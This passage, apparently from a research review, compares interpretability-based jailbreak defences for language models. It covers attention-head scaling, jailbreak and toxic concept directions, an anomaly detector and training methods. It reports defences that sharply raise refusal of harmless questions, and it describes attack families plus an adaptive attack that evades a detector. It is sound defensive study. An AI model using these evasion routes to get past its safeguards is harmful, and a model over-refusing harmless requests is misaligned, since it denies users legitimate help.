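ASGuard then learns a scaling factor for every number in each of these heads' outputs. A head with an output of (2, −1, 4) and factors of (0.5, 1, 0) would write (1, −1, 0). The researchers trained the factors to make the model refuse the reworded requests. They fine-tuned the model on refusals with the factors in place, then removed the factors, so that the model would learn to refuse without relying on these heads.

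The table shows, in per cent, each model's attack success rate and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions it refused. These questions come from OR-Bench-Hard, which is harder than XSTest.

| Model | Attack success, original | Heads disabled | After ASGuard | Harmless questions refused, original | Harmless questions refused, after ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 29 | 8 | 28.9 | 66.8 |
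| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 | 41 | 8 | 12.9 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 | 34 | 19 | 70.5 | 88.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 | 22 | 9 | 43.5 | 69.2 |

MMLU scores barely changed, but all four models refused many more harmless questions. Park and colleagues present ASGuard as a good balance between safety and usefulness, and some alternatives were worse. For example, ordinary fine-tuning with 30% refusals in the data stopped the attack completely in Qwen but made the model refuse 98.5% of the harmless questions. But much of ASGuard's success could still come from making the models more likely to refuse in general.

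The results on other attacks also suggest that ASGuard made the Llama model more cautious overall. After ASGuard repaired the model against attacks that change a request's tense, the success rate of GCG fell from 15% to 1%, and that of an attack that rewrites requests in formal logic fell from 30% to 15%. There is no obvious reason why a repair to heads that process tense would stop GCG's unintelligible suffixes, but greater overall caution would help the model resist both attacks.

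The researchers also trained probes on the heads' outputs to tell past from present tense. The best reached 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the heads mark the request as historical and so prevent refusal, even though the model recognises the harm. The probes support the claim about tense, but the researchers did not measure the harm signal, so this evidence does not distinguish refusal suppression from harmfulness suppression.

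### Separating harm from the jailbreak

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) propose in *JBShield* that a model still recognises the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but the prompt also activates a "jailbreak concept" that outweighs this recognition. This explanation is close to competing computation. They represent the jailbreak concept and a "toxic concept" as directions at the last token. The toxic concept is the main direction in which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones, and the jailbreak concept is the main direction in which an attack's prompts differ from plain harmful ones.

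Their defence flags a prompt when both concepts are strong, then adds the toxic direction to the model's internal state and subtracts the jailbreak direction. Across nine attacks and five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%, and MMLU scores fell by less than 2%. The defence edits only the prompts it flags, which helps limit the drop in MMLU scores.

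Leaving out either edit raised the average success rate only to 12% or 13%, so each edit alone produces most of the reduction. This is expected if both push the model towards refusal. The toxic direction comes from the last token of the prompt, where harmful and harmless requests differ largely in whether the model is going to refuse them.

The researchers also found the words that each direction most resembles. In Mistral 7B, the jailbreak concept for AutoDAN, which often uses role-play, matched "character" and "persona". The concept for requests in Zulu matched "translate", and the concept for requests in Base64 matched "decode". These words describe the form of each attack, so the detector may be recognising that form.

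Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the harmful content of 850 AutoDAN prompts with harmless content. In Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, the defence still flagged about 81% of the prompts as jailbreaks, so it was mostly detecting the jailbreak text around the request. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, it correctly let through 91% to 97% of them, because the toxic concept was weak without a harmful request.

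The objection about wording does not undermine the result for these three models. The detector was also 97% to 98% accurate on AutoDAN's harmful prompts and ordinary harmless requests, and AutoDAN succeeded on 60% to 96% of its attempts without a defence. The signal must therefore have been present in most of the successful jailbreaks, and it came from the request, not the wrapper. This is good evidence against complete harmfulness suppression for these prompts. It also provides a control that Zhao, Huang and colleagues did not report, which is harmless requests in the same templates.

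### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks they had modified to get past their defence. None succeeded on more than 18% of requests in any model, and all of them failed on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, designed a stronger adaptive attack for that model. Against the detector, it succeeded on 46.2% of prompts on average and on 53.4% in the strongest of five main settings. Against the full defence, which also edits the model's internal state, it succeeded on 30.7%. Changing the number of example prompts used to set up the defence didn't remove the weakness.

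This result limits the explanation as well as the defence. If every jailbreak had to activate both concepts, a prompt that got past the detector should not have produced a harmful answer. The two concepts may describe existing attacks well, but a jailbreak can work without activating both. Derya and Sunar also point out that JBShield needs a separate direction for each family of attack, so the defender has to know which family to expect.

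Their replacement measures the cosine similarity with the refusal direction in three layers and at the last five tokens, which gives a list f of 15 numbers for each prompt. It then computes how far the prompt is from a group of ordinary prompts:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the group's average and Σ describes how its members usually vary, so a deviation counts for more in directions where they vary little. The detector flags a prompt that is far from both the harmless and harmful groups, and it requires no examples of jailbreaks.

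The new detector caught all 164 of the adaptive prompts tested, at a threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts by mistake. A new attack designed with full knowledge of the detector succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps. The detector was weaker than JBShield against three established attacks. It caught 58% of PAIR prompts (JBShield caught 77%), 72% of AutoDAN prompts (JBShield 97%) and 88% of GCG prompts (JBShield 98%).

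Derya and Sunar suggest that PAIR's natural wording produces internal states close to those of harmless prompts. But the detector would also miss PAIR prompts if they looked like plain harmful requests, and *HARC* measured a strong refusal signal for PAIR in a related Llama model. The detector's success on suffix prompts shows that they have unusual internal states, which helps catch them but doesn't establish what makes the model comply.

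### Different training leaves refusal in different places

Most of these defences start from models that a company had already trained to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, instead used three methods to train three base models to refuse, and examined where the refusal behaviour ended up. The first method, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate example replies. The second is supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third, ORPO, is a form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse replies.

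The researchers patched activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find the components with the largest effects on refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main component after supervised fine-tuning was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen3 8B, MLPs had the largest effects under all three training methods. In Gemma 2 9B, the effects were spread evenly across components after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but were uneven and mostly in MLPs after training with reasoning.

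The table gives attack success rates on two sets of jailbreak prompts and the share of harmless XSTest questions refused, all in per cent.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
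| Gemma 2 9B, with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar attacks. Qwen resisted these better but remained vulnerable to encoded requests. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to whether each model's refusal depends on attention heads or on MLPs.

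That link is uncertain. Gemma's refusal was spread evenly after both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, yet the StrongREJECT attacks succeeded on 31.0% of prompts against one version and none against the other. The ranking of components in both versions also changed considerably when the researchers resampled their data. The two versions differed in training data as well as method, because ORPO needs paired replies.

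The finding that refusal ends up in different components is better supported. Disabling the heads that Park and colleagues identified cut the attack's success by 13 points in Llama but by only 4 in Gemma. An explanation based on particular attention heads may therefore fit one model and fail in another, even with the same prompt.

The side effects of a repair also vary between models. Nguyen and colleagues added a refusal vector to the fine-tuned models and measured their accuracy on a subset of MMLU. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 35.5% to zero at a steering strength of 10. In Gemma it stayed between 53% and 55% throughout. A researcher who tested only Gemma would conclude that the repair affected refusal alone, while one who tested only Llama might attribute the drop in successful jailbreaks to general damage to the model.
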